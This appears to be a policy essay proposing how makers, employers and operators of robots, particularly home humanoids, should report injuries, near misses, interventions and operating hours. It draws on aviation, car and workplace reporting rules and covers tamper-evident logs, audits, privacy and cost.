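### Incidents in tiers by harm

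Companies should report harm whether or not the robot malfunctioned. The table lists four proposed tiers, with deadlines that depend mainly on how badly someone was hurt. Most of the triggers come from OSHA's and NHTSA's rules, so many companies already know how to apply them.

| Tier | Trigger | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | A death, a hospital admission for treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye | Short notice in 24 hours, full report in 10 days |
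| Moderate | Any other injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid, any loss of consciousness, a fire, or more than $1,000 of damage to property other than the robot | 10 days |
| Minor | Any other injury, including an alleged one | Monthly list |
| Near miss | An event on a published list | Monthly list |

A robot would count as involved if it, or something it was holding or had moved, touched the person or property. It would also count if someone got hurt while freeing, cleaning or repairing it, or if anyone alleged that it had contributed to the incident. Data on strains from a faster pace of work would still have to come from employers' injury logs, because no single event causes these strains.

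The main alternative is to require reports only of defects or malfunctions. This would produce fewer and more useful reports, but a maker would have to decide whether its robot had malfunctioned before it knew whether to report, and it would have an obvious interest in the answer. For example, if a robot closes a cupboard door on a child's hand, its software may have worked as designed, and the maker may sincerely blame the child. If the rule instead required reports of harm, the maker would only need to know that the door hurt the child.

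Ingold proposes tiers based on what a robot can do, from stationary assistants up to humanoids that care for children or elderly people. The tiers are a sensible way to decide which makers must report monthly figures, since intervention counts for robot vacuums are unnecessary. They work less well for sorting accidents, because a broken wrist is equally serious whichever robot caused it.

A 24-hour notice is worth requiring, even though a single deadline of several days, like NHTSA's five, would be simpler. Thousands of robots can share the same software, so a fault that injures one person today could injure another tomorrow. A robot may also overwrite its recordings. The notice should contain only what a company can send before it understands the accident: the time, the place, the injury, the robot's model and software version, and confirmation that the company has saved the robot's data.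 According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, similarly gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report others.

### The American drone accident rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had to choose similar thresholds for drones that weigh less than 55 pounds. It first proposed that pilots report any injury and any damage to property other than the drone. Commenters found this too broad and suggested damage thresholds from $100 to $25,000, according to the FAA in the Federal Register (2016). Under the final rule, pilots have ten days to report a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or damage above $500. The threshold was still $500 in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Safety event reporting*, so a decade of inflation has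 made the rule stricter. A robot rule should adjust its threshold for inflation.

The FAA's way of measuring damage is worth copying. It uses the lower of the repair cost and the market value, so a pilot who breaks a $200 chair that would cost $600 to repair doesn't have to report it. It also excludes damage to the drone itself. The same exclusion for humanoids would leave out falls that damage only the robot.

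The FAA's threshold of "serious" injury is too high for robots. It means level 3 or above on a six-level medical scale, which usually involves a night in hospital. Many injuries a home robot is likely to cause, such as a burned hand or a cut, would fall below it. FAA guidance, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.9 accident reporting*, lists broken bones and cuts that need stitches as level 3 injuries, but only if the person requires hospitalization. Pilots might therefore disagree about whether to report a broken finger. It is easier to judge whether someone needed more than first aid, as employers already do for OSHA.

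Loss of consciousness is a better trigger for a report because bystanders can usually recognize it. The FAA added it partly because its rules generally prohibit flying drones over people, so a drone knocking someone out suggests that the pilot broke those rules.

Two industry groups, the American Chemistry Council and Associated General Contractors of America, wanted the FAA to exempt workplace injuries from reporting if OSHA's rules already cover them, but the final rule has no such exemption. A robot reporting scheme shouldn't have one either, because OSHA's records don't identify robots.

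Weight would be another simple threshold. The National Transportation Safety Board once counted damage to a drone as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds. According to the Federal Register (2022), the board wanted to avoid investigating many small crashes that raised no significant safety issue. But weight is a poor guide to the danger of a robot with hands, since a light arm can hold a knife or a kettle.

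On the drone form, the drone's registration number, make and model are optional, and a pilot can't change a report after submitting it, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026). An investigator may therefore not know which product hurt someone. A robot form should require the model, serial number, software version and control mode at the moment of harm. It should also let companies add facts later, while the regulator keeps the original version.

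### A short list of near misses

In 2016 the FAA refused to require reports of drones that lost their radio link or flew away, because its main purpose was to find pilots who had broken its rules and caused accidents. The pilots' union ALPA argued that such reports would provide hard data on reliability.

By 2025 the FAA was proposing to collect something close to that, at least from companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, these companies would report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and each drone's total flight hours. They can handle more paperwork than a single pilot, so the proposal isn't quite a reversal. On 3 December, four days before the final rule's legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under White House review.

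For robots, a regulator could start with five near misses:

- The robot moves after a stop command, or while someone is freeing, cleaning or repairing it.
- It drops something hot, sharp or heavier than two kilograms within two metres of a person.
- It falls over within two metres of a person.
- It loses its connection while a remote operator is moving it.
- A person stops it or takes control while it is moving within half a metre of somebody else.

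The distances and the weight are guesses that a regulator should revise as reports come in. The list also needs a catch-all rule, because nobody can predict everything a robot with hands might do. The FDA's test would work here. It would require companies to report any other malfunction likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it recurred.

NHTSA left out near misses partly because of the extra work, but software can mostly detect these five events by itself. Leaving them out would also mean waiting for injuries to show a pattern, which may take a long time while fleets are small.

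### Interventions

The table sorts interventions by who acts and what changes. It includes protective stops and abandoned tasks, although no person acts in either. If a regulator left them out, a company could lower its intervention count by programming its robots to abandon tasks instead of requesting help.

| Type | Who acts | What changes | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote advice | A distant worker | The robot gets a new goal but still controls its own movement | Monthly total |
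| Teleoperation | A distant operator | The operator takes over the robot's movement in mid-task | Monthly total |
| Physical rescue | Someone on site | The person moves the robot, or an object it is stuck on, by hand | Monthly total, plus an individual report if the robot had trapped someone or blocked an exit |
| Emergency stop | Anyone, on site or remotely | The robot halts on a person's command | Individual report |
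| Protective stop | The robot's safety system | The robot halts by itself | Monthly total, plus an individual report if it had touched someone |
| Abandoned task | The robot's software | The robot gives up before finishing | Monthly total |

Any intervention that also meets the description of an incident or a listed near miss would need an individual report as well.

Emergency stops should be reported individually because a person saw something worrying enough to halt the machine. A warehouse robot may make a protective stop every time a worker walks past, so reporting each of those would make other reports hard to find. Remote advice is also too routine to report case by case, though a sudden change in the total could show that a software update had gone wrong.

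Each report would have to be short. Suppose 1,000 robots each work four hours a day and someone presses the stop button once every 500 robot-hours. At NHTSA's estimate of about two hours per report, the resulting 2,920 stops a year would take 5,840 hours to report, the work of nearly three full-time employees. A computer could instead fill in one line per stop, with the time, task, control mode, software version and distance to the nearest person, and the regulator could ask for a narrative when it wanted one.

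Human actions that need no report include a logged test of the stop button, an ordinary change of instructions ("leave the plates and do the towels"), and scheduled teleoperation, which should be counted in the robot's hours. Companies also shouldn't have to report bad work that endangers nobody, such as a crooked fold.

One problem can lead to several interventions. If a robot gets stuck behind a chair, a remote worker may suggest another route, then take control, then ask the owner to drag the robot out. A company could count that as one intervention or three. It should count one episode, classified by the last type of help the robot needed, and start a new episode only after the robot has worked by itself for a full minute. The one-minute threshold is arbitrary, but every company would use the same one.

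#### Would counting discourage people from stepping in?

The best argument against counting interventions is that a supervisor who knows every stop counts against the company may wait another second before pressing the button. The same argument applies to test drivers of self-driving cars.

But even if regulators didn't collect the figures, companies would still count interventions and feel some pressure to reduce them. Customers want robots that need little help, and Figure set itself a target of zero interventions per shift at BMW's plant.

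To limit the damage, regulators shouldn't set a maximum intervention rate or fine a company for having a high one. They should penalize companies only for missing or false records. Employers shouldn't be able to discipline a worker for an unnecessary stop. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a partial precedent. According to the Federal Register, the FAA doesn't use reports to the system against the people who file them.

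Comparing emergency stops with contacts and near misses would also help show whether supervisors are waiting too long. People may still step in less readily than before, so a regulator should ask operators anonymously whether they feel pressure not to intervene.

### Robot-hours

Counts of incidents and interventions need a denominator, such as the hours that robots operate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rise in reported AI incidents can mean more harm per use, more use, or a greater tendency to notice and report harm. For self-driving cars, they could divide the number of incidents by the autonomous miles that companies had reported to California. They had no such record for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.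 Robot researchers will have to rely on similarly rough estimates unless somebody collects operating hours.

A robot-hour should mean an hour in which the robot's motors have power, including time when it stands still. Counting only hours in motion would leave out some of the risk, because a motionless humanoid can still topple onto a child. The main alternative is to count tasks, which works well for comparing robots that do the same job, such as laundry robots by injuries per 100,000 towels. But different tasks, such as folding towels and loading dishwashers, can't be added into a meaningful total, and a company could inflate its count by splitting one task into five.

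Companies should divide operating hours into autonomous (including when someone is watching), assisted (when a remote worker is giving advice) and teleoperated. They should also separate hours when people could be nearby from hours when nobody could. Suppose a warehouse robot works 10,000 hours, 9,000 of them behind a locked fence, and causes three injuries, all in the other 1,000 hours. Its injury rate is 0.3 per 1,000 hours overall but 3 per 1,000 hours around people. A buyer who plans to use it in a hospital corridor needs the higher figure.

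The robot's own cameras are a bad way to decide whether people were present. If a robot fails to notice people, it will record those hours as empty, and the same failure could cause it to hit someone. It would be safer to assume people were present unless a fence or locked door kept them out. Nearly all hours in homes would then count as occupied, which is close enough to the truth. This would also protect privacy, because the company wouldn't have to record when a family was at home.

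Three modes, each with and without people present, make six totals per robot model and software version each month. NHTSA declined to collect mileage from car companies partly because of the work involved, but a company whose robots already send it data could calculate these totals in seconds. Some drone operators already send the FAA their flight data by the tenth of each month, and the FAA's *UAS Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* (2020) explains that the agency compares it with accident data. The proposed drone rule would also require monthly flight totals, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*.

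#### How a change of mode can improve a rate

Suppose a company's robots need 100 interventions in 1,000 autonomous hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. The hardest 200 hours account for 80 of the interventions. The next month, the company has remote operators do all the work in the hardest 200 hours, and the software handles the rest exactly as before.

| | First month | Second month |
| --- | --- | --- |
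| Autonomous hours | 1,000 | 800 |
| Teleoperated hours | 0 | 200 |
| Interventions | 100 | 20 |
| Interventions per autonomous hour | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The intervention rate has fallen by 75%, even though the software hasn't improved. Dividing by all 1,000 hours would be more misleading, because the second month's rate would be 0.02 interventions per hour.

Splitting the hours by mode shows the change, with teleoperation rising from none of the hours to 20%. The time people spent helping the robots shows it too. If each intervention takes three minutes, that time rose from 5 hours in the first month to 201 in the second. The company may have had a good reason for the change, and using operators for the hardest jobs may well be safer. But it couldn't honestly present the lower rate as progress in autonomy.

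### What zero injuries can show

Most robot fleets will have no severe injuries in their first year, and their makers will want to advertise that. The "rule of three" estimates how much such a record proves. If a fleet has had no severe injuries in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit on its severe injury rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3, which means *r* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, *n* hours without an injury would occur less than 5% of the time.

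A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work four hours a day accumulates 1.46 million hours in a year. If there are no injuries in that time, the upper limit on the injury rate is 3 divided by 1.46 million, or about 2 per million hours. The table gives the limit for fleets of other sizes that work the same daily hours without an injury.

| Robots | Hours in a year | Upper limit per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
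| 10 | 14,600 | 205 |
| 100 | 146,000 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,460,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 14,600,000 | 0.2 |

A year without injuries among ten robots is therefore consistent with a true rate of one injury every 4,900 hours. At that rate, 1,000 homes with one robot each would have 300 injuries a year. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, the ten robots would have to work for about 205 years without injuring anyone.

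Software updates make the problem worse. If the maker of the 1,000 robots releases a substantially new version every month, each version gets only about 122,000 hours, and its upper limit is about 25 per million hours. Hours from older versions still provide some evidence about the newest one, because most updates don't change everything, but the maker can't assume that all of them apply.

The limit also assumes that the company hears about every injury. If it learns of only half, the correct figure is roughly 6/*n*. And injuries may not be independent, because one faulty update can hurt people in many homes on the same day.

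Small fleets should have to report, even though each one's figures are weak evidence and OSHA partly exempts small employers. Fifty small makers with 20 robots each would together have as many hours as the 1,000-robot fleet, and their pooled reports could reveal a fault in a gripper or software model that several of them had bought from the same supplier. Small makers could reasonably file their hours once a year instead of monthly, and their published figures should be counts and hours, with no ranking by rate. A small maker will also learn more from near misses than from injuries, because it will have some near misses but few or no injuries.

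### Four borderline events

| Event | Report | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home: a robot leaves a laundry basket on the stairs, and an hour later a visitor trips over it and needs stitches | Moderate incident, 10 days | The robot had moved the basket, and the visitor needed medical treatment |
| Home: the owner presses the stop button because the robot is about to put a wool jumper in a hot wash | One line in the list of emergency stops | Somebody pressed the button |
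| Warehouse: a worker pulls a jammed box from a stopped robot, whose arm then moves and catches her sleeve without hurting her | Near miss, monthly list | The robot moved while someone was freeing it |
| Warehouse: a forklift driver reverses into a parked humanoid, which falls and does $1,400 of damage to a shelf and $8,000 to itself | Moderate incident, 10 days | The damage to the shelf is above $1,000 |

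The basket is the hardest case because the robot had moved it but wasn't there when the visitor fell. A rule that covered every object a robot had ever moved would be far too broad. A limit of 24 hours after the robot moves an object seems reasonable, with an exception if somebody blames the robot for a later accident.

The company will have to record the stop over the jumper, even though it is useless as safety information. One unnecessary line in a file is better than letting companies leave out stops they consider harmless, because they would again be deciding what might have happened, as they did with disengagements.

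The caught sleeve is probably the most valuable report of the four. Workers have died while clearing jams and cleaning sensors, and a regulator that saw 30 such near misses with one robot model could act before anyone got hurt. The forklift accident isn't the robot's fault, but a few reports like it would show how easily the model falls over and what it hits when it falls.

### What the sensors would miss

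Automatic detection works best for events that the robot itself registers, such as a stop command or a lost connection, and worst for harm to people that draws no immediate attention. Suppose a robot turns from the sink and its forearm slowly pushes a toddler against a cupboard. The child doesn't cry, the robot finishes its turn, and the parent finds a bruise only at bath time.

The Knightscope robot that bruised a child in 2016 registered no vibration alert. Better touch sensors would help detect such contact, but only on the parts of the robot that have them. According to Ingold, the Figure 03 humanoid has hand sensors that can detect a force of three grams, and foam padding on its limbs. The hands could presumably feel a child's hair, but their sensors would not help if the robot pushed the child with its elbow. Padding makes a collision gentler, but it may also soften the jolt that would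 otherwise trigger an alert. A robot that carries laundry also touches soft things all day, so its software has to ignore most soft contact.

Other harms involve no contact with the robot. A child can slip on water the robot spilled, swallow a button it left on the floor, or get shut in a room when it closes a door.

A maker could measure part of this blind spot with a child-sized dummy. Suppose testers stage 20 soft contacts at different points on the robot's body and the robot registers 12, or 60%. If its fleet then records 30 contacts with children in a year, the best estimate of the true number is 50. With only 20 trials, anything from about 37 to 83 would be plausible, and real children behave less predictably than dummies. Makers should report the detection rate next to the count, because otherwise a robot that registered only three of the 20 staged contacts could appear safer simply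 because it missed more of them.

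## Who should report, who should check, and what should be public

A robot's sensors miss some injuries, so the maker can't be the only one with a duty to report them. But if everyone has to report everything, a regulator will get several versions of each accident. If each party is allowed to rely on the others to report, the regulator may not hear about an accident at all.

### Dividing the duties

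The table gives each party a duty that matches what it is likely to know.

| Party | What it is likely to know | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker, or the importer of a foreign robot | The robot's data, customers' complaints and the fleet's hours | Full reports on incidents and near misses, plus monthly totals of hours and interventions |
| Software supplier | Which makers' robots run the same software | Warn the regulator and every affected maker about a fault that could injure someone |
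| Employer, or any business that uses the robot | Who got hurt, and how badly | Notify the regulator and the maker of severe and moderate injuries |
| Household | What happened in the room | None, but the maker must provide an easy way to report |
| Remote-operation contractor | Who was controlling the robot, and what they saw | Save the session record and send it to the maker the same day |

A business's duty to report should cover accidents involving customers and visitors as well as workers, so that it includes cases like the Knightscope robot's collision with a child. Households shouldn't have a legal duty to report, because a parent who fears a fine for reporting late may not report at all.

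Ingold asks who is liable when a home robot injures someone: the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model, the company that combined them, or the owner who gave a vague command. Courts may take years to settle that. Incidents still need to be reported in the meantime, so the duty to report should depend on what each party knows, and a report shouldn't count as an admission of fault.

Suppose a hotel rents a humanoid robot, and it drops a crate of plates on a kitchen worker's foot and breaks two toes while a contractor's employee in another country is moving its arms. The hotel notifies the regulator, receives an event number and passes the number to the robot's maker. The contractor sends the maker its session record, and the maker files the full report under the same number, so the regulator can count both reports as one event. If the hotel and the maker file without knowing about each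 other, software can match their reports by the robot's serial number and the time of the incident.

The hotel and the robot maker should both have to file, even if each believes the other already has, so that incidents don't go unreported. NHTSA stopped requiring most duplicate reports in 2025, which makes sense when two companies would send the same sensor data. But a hotel and a robot maker know different things, and when only one of them files, the regulator can ask the other why it didn't.

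### One agency or a shared form

Ingold lists several bodies that each have only partial authority over home robots, including the consumer-product and workplace regulators, the Federal Trade Commission, the standards agency NIST, state attorneys general and state privacy regulators. The article proposes a single point of accountability, which could be a lead agency or something like a "National Robotics Safety Board".

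A single agency would build expertise and see when the same gripper fails in both factories and kitchens. But creating it would require a new law, and Ingold concedes that new federal frameworks are unlikely in the near term. It would also have to take powers from CPSC and OSHA or duplicate them. If it resembled the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, CPSC and OSHA would still have to handle enforcement.

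The alternative is one website and one form, with software that sends each report to every agency with authority over it. CPSC would get the kitchen accident, OSHA would get the factory accident, and both would see that the robots used the same gripper. This fits the view of Bommasani and colleagues that regulators can often act on reported AI harms without new powers, and that reviewing their existing powers shows where the gaps are.

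Shared intake seems the better first step, but it has two weaknesses. Each agency may assume that another is handling a case, so the system should assign every severe incident to a named lead agency within a day or two. The law that keeps companies' hazard reports to CPSC mostly secret would also still apply, so Congress would probably have to create a separate duty to report robot incidents, with its own publication rules. Congress would also have to decide who handles robots in public places. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) reports that rules there vary by city and responsibilities are often unclear.

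### The "ethical black box"

Whoever receives the reports will need a record to compare them with. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder in robots designed to interact with people.

The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it can't affect the robot's behaviour. It can record sensor readings, the position the software commanded for each motor, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Comparing the commanded and actual positions is especially useful for tracing a fault. If the software set an arm to stop at 40 degrees and it swung to 70, investigators should look for a mechanical fault, but if the command was for 70, they should look at whatever issued the command. When the memory fills up, the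 box overwrites its oldest records.

The draft is a good start, but it makes too much optional. Each operational record must have a time and a checksum, but motor positions, touch, video and decisions are optional, so a robot could comply while recording almost nothing. The serial number and robot version are also optional, and it has no standard field for whether a person was teleoperating the robot, though a maker could add one. For general-purpose robots, all of these except video should be compulsory.

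#### A staged accident

The same research group tested its recorder in accidents acted out by volunteers. The group's 2020 paper, *Robot Accident Investigation*, set out the plan, in which volunteers would play the victim, the witnesses and the investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these exercises, held in Bristol in February 2024.

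A volunteer playing a warehouse worker named Paul wore a powered frame that helps its user lift things. In the story, Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored advice to take a break and kept lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box fell on his face, and he said the frame had stopped him from raising his hands. Two investigators who didn't know the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

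The investigators solved the second accident by noticing that every value in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which they correctly interpreted as a loss of power. They couldn't settle what happened in the first. The log recorded no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. But the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity had failed to record that day because of a real fault that wasn't in the script, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion.

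A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so in their debriefing the investigators recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. They also found the data hard to read and wanted a way to replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive even if it records only part of what happened.

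This was one staged case, and the lead investigator had co-written the 2020 paper, so it can't show how well ordinary inspectors would do. It does give a realistic idea of what a recorder needs. For example, the frame logged 12 values once a second, which is too slow for a humanoid, whose kick or stumble may last less than a second.

### Logs that are hard to alter

The checksum in the draft standard can catch accidental damage to a record but not deliberate editing, because anyone who changes a record can calculate a new checksum. A hash chain would solve this by including in each record a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing one record would change every later fingerprint. If the maker sent the regulator the latest fingerprint every night, it couldn't rewrite last week's log without creating a mismatch. The fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and reveals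 nothing about the home.

NHTSA declined to require cryptographic ledgers for cars, but a new scheme for robots could include this much simpler version from the start.

A hash chain can show that somebody changed a log, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a specification for an independent monitor, gives an example. If the monitor takes its reference reading while the robot is still starting up, one of its checks may stop working without any sign in the record. The specification sets 11 requirements, each with a test an outsider could run, but includes no trial on real robots.

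### Audits, matching and whistleblowers

An auditor should sample the raw logs, because filed reports can't include an event that nobody filed. Suppose a company leaves out 5% of its reportable emergency stops. An auditor who picks 60 reportable stops at random from its logs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the company didn't report. If it leaves out 2%, the chance is 70%.

Audits of logs won't find injuries that the robot didn't detect. To find those, a regulator needs records from people, such as hospital records, insurance claims and workers' own reports. With two independent lists of injuries, the regulator can also estimate how many are missing from both.

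Suppose makers report 70 workplace injuries in a year, employers report 60, and 42 injuries are on both lists. The makers reported 42 of the employers' 60, or 70%. If they also reported 70% of all injuries, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 88 different injuries, so about 12 are missing from both. This estimate will be too low if the same injuries tend to end up on both lists, perhaps because they are severe or because employers tell the makers about them. Separate estimates for severe and minor injuries would help, as would a third list from workers' compensation claims.

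Hospitals and insurers would need a "robot involved" box on their forms. A nurse won't know the serial number, but the date, the area and the type of injury will often be enough to match the record to an incident report. The regulator should do the matching itself, so that no maker receives a patient's records.

Employees can report things that logs don't contain, such as an instruction to classify emergency stops as tests. Bommasani and colleagues argue that clear protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators can bring out more than AI companies disclose on their own. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, although dozens of employees had access to a message about it, and any of them could have reported it through a protected channel.

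Remote operators are harder to protect, because many may work for a contractor abroad, where American employment law may not help them. A rule could still apply to the maker, voiding any contract term that stops operators from talking to the regulator and penalizing the maker if it drops a contractor in retaliation.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Most useful safety information comes from people who made an honest mistake, whereas whistleblowers usually report wrongdoing. Aviation has collected reports of such mistakes for 50 years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and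 narrowly missed the mountain, but their airline had warned only its own pilots.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots and others did not trust an agency that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over. The FAA still pays for the system. NASA bars the system's analysts from ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. The analysts remove names and other identifying details from reports. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy.

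#### The immunity rule

The reporter also gets limited protection from penalties. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
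- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* offers drone operators the same waiver, so the system already covers some people who operate machines remotely.

#### Why the counts are not rates

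ASRS now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA, and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts. But the number of reports depends on who decides to file. *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, says pilots often file to get the waiver. In February 2026, flight attendants sent 1,302 reports and air traffic controllers sent 266. These counts don't show which group saw more hazards, since controllers also have a separate reporting programme.

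Most reports are unverified, and fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA recommends using them to identify hazards, not to work out trends. One detailed report of a confusing approach gives enough information to correct the chart, regardless of how many other crews had the same trouble.

#### Would it suit robot operators?

The waiver would do little to protect most robot operators. Pilots fear losing a government-issued certificate, but remote robot operators usually have no licence and are more likely to fear losing their jobs. Protecting them would require a ban on dismissing or disciplining people for their reports.

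Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. If a report describes a humanoid that nearly dropped a kettle in a care home at 3:12 p.m., the employer can look up who was operating it. The analysts would have to remove the exact time, the site and perhaps the task before sharing the report.

Still, such a system could collect information that automatic logs can't. An operator could explain that the video delay gets worse every evening, or that supervisors complain about unnecessary stops. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* stresses that these systems are good at finding out why something went wrong, but need the cooperation of the people who will use them. Robot operators mostly lack the unions and common training that pilots have, so a reporting system for them would probably start slowly.

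NASA already runs a confidential reporting system for railways and could run one for robots. NIOSH is another candidate because it investigates workplace injuries but doesn't fine employers. Whichever agency runs the system, the protection for confidential reports should apply only to individuals. A maker would still have to report every listed incident and near miss, and couldn't gain immunity by sending in a confidential report.

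### Video from homes

The best evidence of an accident at home is often video of a family's private life. In *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, Grieman says a robot's black box should record everything the robot acts on, including sound and images, but the draft standard for the black box makes the camera and microphone optional.

Video is more expensive to store than motion and control data, which is one reason to treat it separately. Four cameras that each produce 2 megabits a second fill 14.4 gigabytes in a four-hour working day. Motion and control data at 100 kilobytes a second would take up 1.4 gigabytes in the same time. A month of motion and control data therefore needs about as much space as three days of video.

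The table proposes rules for home robots. The time limits are judgement calls.

| Data | Routine storage | After an incident | Who may see it | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion, touch, control mode and software version | 30 days | Until the regulator closes the case | The maker's safety staff and the regulator | A summary |
| Video | 24 hours, on the robot only | From two minutes before to ten minutes after, until the case closes | The same people, plus the household and anyone injured | Nothing, unless everyone identifiable agrees |
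| Sound | None | None, unless the household has chosen to record it | As for video | Nothing |
| Map of the home | As long as the robot needs it | A sketch of the room | The maker's safety staff and the regulator | Nothing |

Because the robot keeps video for 24 hours, a parent who finds a bruise at bath time has a chance to save the recording. If a doctor finds a fracture three days later, the video will be gone, but the motion data will still show where the robot's arm was. Keeping video for a month would solve more cases, but it would also leave a month of family life on a machine that somebody could steal or hack.

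A household should be able to refuse to hand over video of a near miss. If someone is severely injured, the regulator should be able to demand the video, and the owner shouldn't be able to delete it, because the injured person may be a guest or a cleaner. The maker shouldn't use saved footage to train its software or advertise its robots without separate permission, and it should log the name of every employee or contractor who views the footage.

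Existing privacy laws fit these situations badly. Ingold notes that Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers and sets damages at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A robot that scans the faces of ten party guests could cost its maker $10,000 to $50,000, if each guest counts as one violation. Federal rules also require parents' consent before a company passively collects data from children under 13, and a robot can't always tell a child from an adult. A reporting law should therefore state that makers may save a short recording after an incident. Otherwise a company could cite privacy law to justify deleting the evidence.

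Published reports can identify people even without video. In a small town, "A humanoid broke the arm of a four-year-old twin" may be enough to identify the family. For incidents in homes, the regulator should publish the state, the month and an age range. For workplace incidents, it can name the site, as OSHA already does in its injury data, but not the worker.

### Trade secrets and public accounts

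NHTSA tells car companies that it will publish most crash details because anyone can usually get such information from the police. Publication is more important for robot incidents that police don't see, such as a spill in a kitchen, even though a robot maker could argue that NHTSA's reason doesn't apply to them. The maker's account may be the only one the public ever gets.

An incident narrative might reveal things that robot makers have good reason to protect, such as the layout of a customer's warehouse, an unreleased product or a security flaw that hackers could use before the maker fixes it. The simplest solution is to split the report into a public part and a technical part that goes only to the regulator. The public part would contain what a person in the room could have seen, plus the control mode, the software version and what the maker has done about the problem.

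For the hotel accident, the public part could read: "While a remote operator was moving the robot's arms, the left gripper opened and dropped a crate on a worker's foot." The technical part would explain how the grip controller misjudged the crate's weight. A restaurant that rents the same robot would learn what to watch for from the public part, which would reveal very little to a rival.

### The industry's case

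Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, has published six recommendations for federal policy. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) covered them at the end of July. The original, Agility Robotics' *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future*, asks the government to:

1. support American manufacturing and supply chains
2. adopt a national strategy for competition with China, including tariffs
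3. give priority to voluntary safety standards "rather than prescriptive regulation"
4. train robot technicians and reward employers that use robots to reduce safety incidents
5. help customers buy robots, for example through tax incentives
6. define how civilian agencies and the military can buy humanoids.

Agility doesn't propose a duty to report incidents. But its fourth recommendation would be hard to carry out without one, because the government can't reward employers for reducing injuries unless it has reliable injury records, including for injuries that robots cause. Its fifth recommendation mentions federal data sharing, but as a way to speed up sales.

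Voluntary standards have advantages for a young industry because engineers can revise them faster than Congress can amend a law, and nobody yet knows the best way to make a walking robot safe. *Embodied AI* (2025), an academic review of the risks, recommends mandatory testing and certification instead. A reporting duty is compatible with either approach. It doesn't specify how to build a robot, and the reports would show whether voluntary standards were working.

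#### What reporting would cost

NHTSA puts the labour cost of a crash report that takes two hours at $252.58. An engineer works half of that time, and managers and a lawyer work the rest. By NHTSA's figures, the average company with self-driving cars files 83 reports a year, which would take 166 hours and cost about $21,000.

The table applies NHTSA's hourly cost of $126.29 to an invented fleet of 1,000 home robots. The event counts are assumptions, as are all the times except the two hours per full report.

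| Task | Hours a year | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 full reports and updates, at two hours each | 140 | $17,700 |
| 300 minor injuries and near misses, at 15 minutes each | 75 | $9,500 |
| 12 monthly totals, at two hours each | 24 | $3,000 |
| Learning the rules | 20 | $2,500 |
| Total | 259 | $32,700 |

That is about $33 per robot per year, or roughly half a percent of what 1X charges to rent its humanoid for a year. Software would file emergency-stop reports automatically. The estimate leaves out building the logging software, storing the data and paying for audits, which could easily cost more than the paperwork in the first year.

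Small companies have a stronger complaint. A maker with 20 robots would have a fiftieth as many events as the larger maker, but would need the same 20 hours to learn the rules. If it filed its totals once a year, it would spend about 26 hours and $3,300. That is $166 per robot, five times what the larger maker would spend per robot. The regulator could reduce this cost by providing free reporting software or by letting a supplier file for several small makers.

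#### Rankings and state rules

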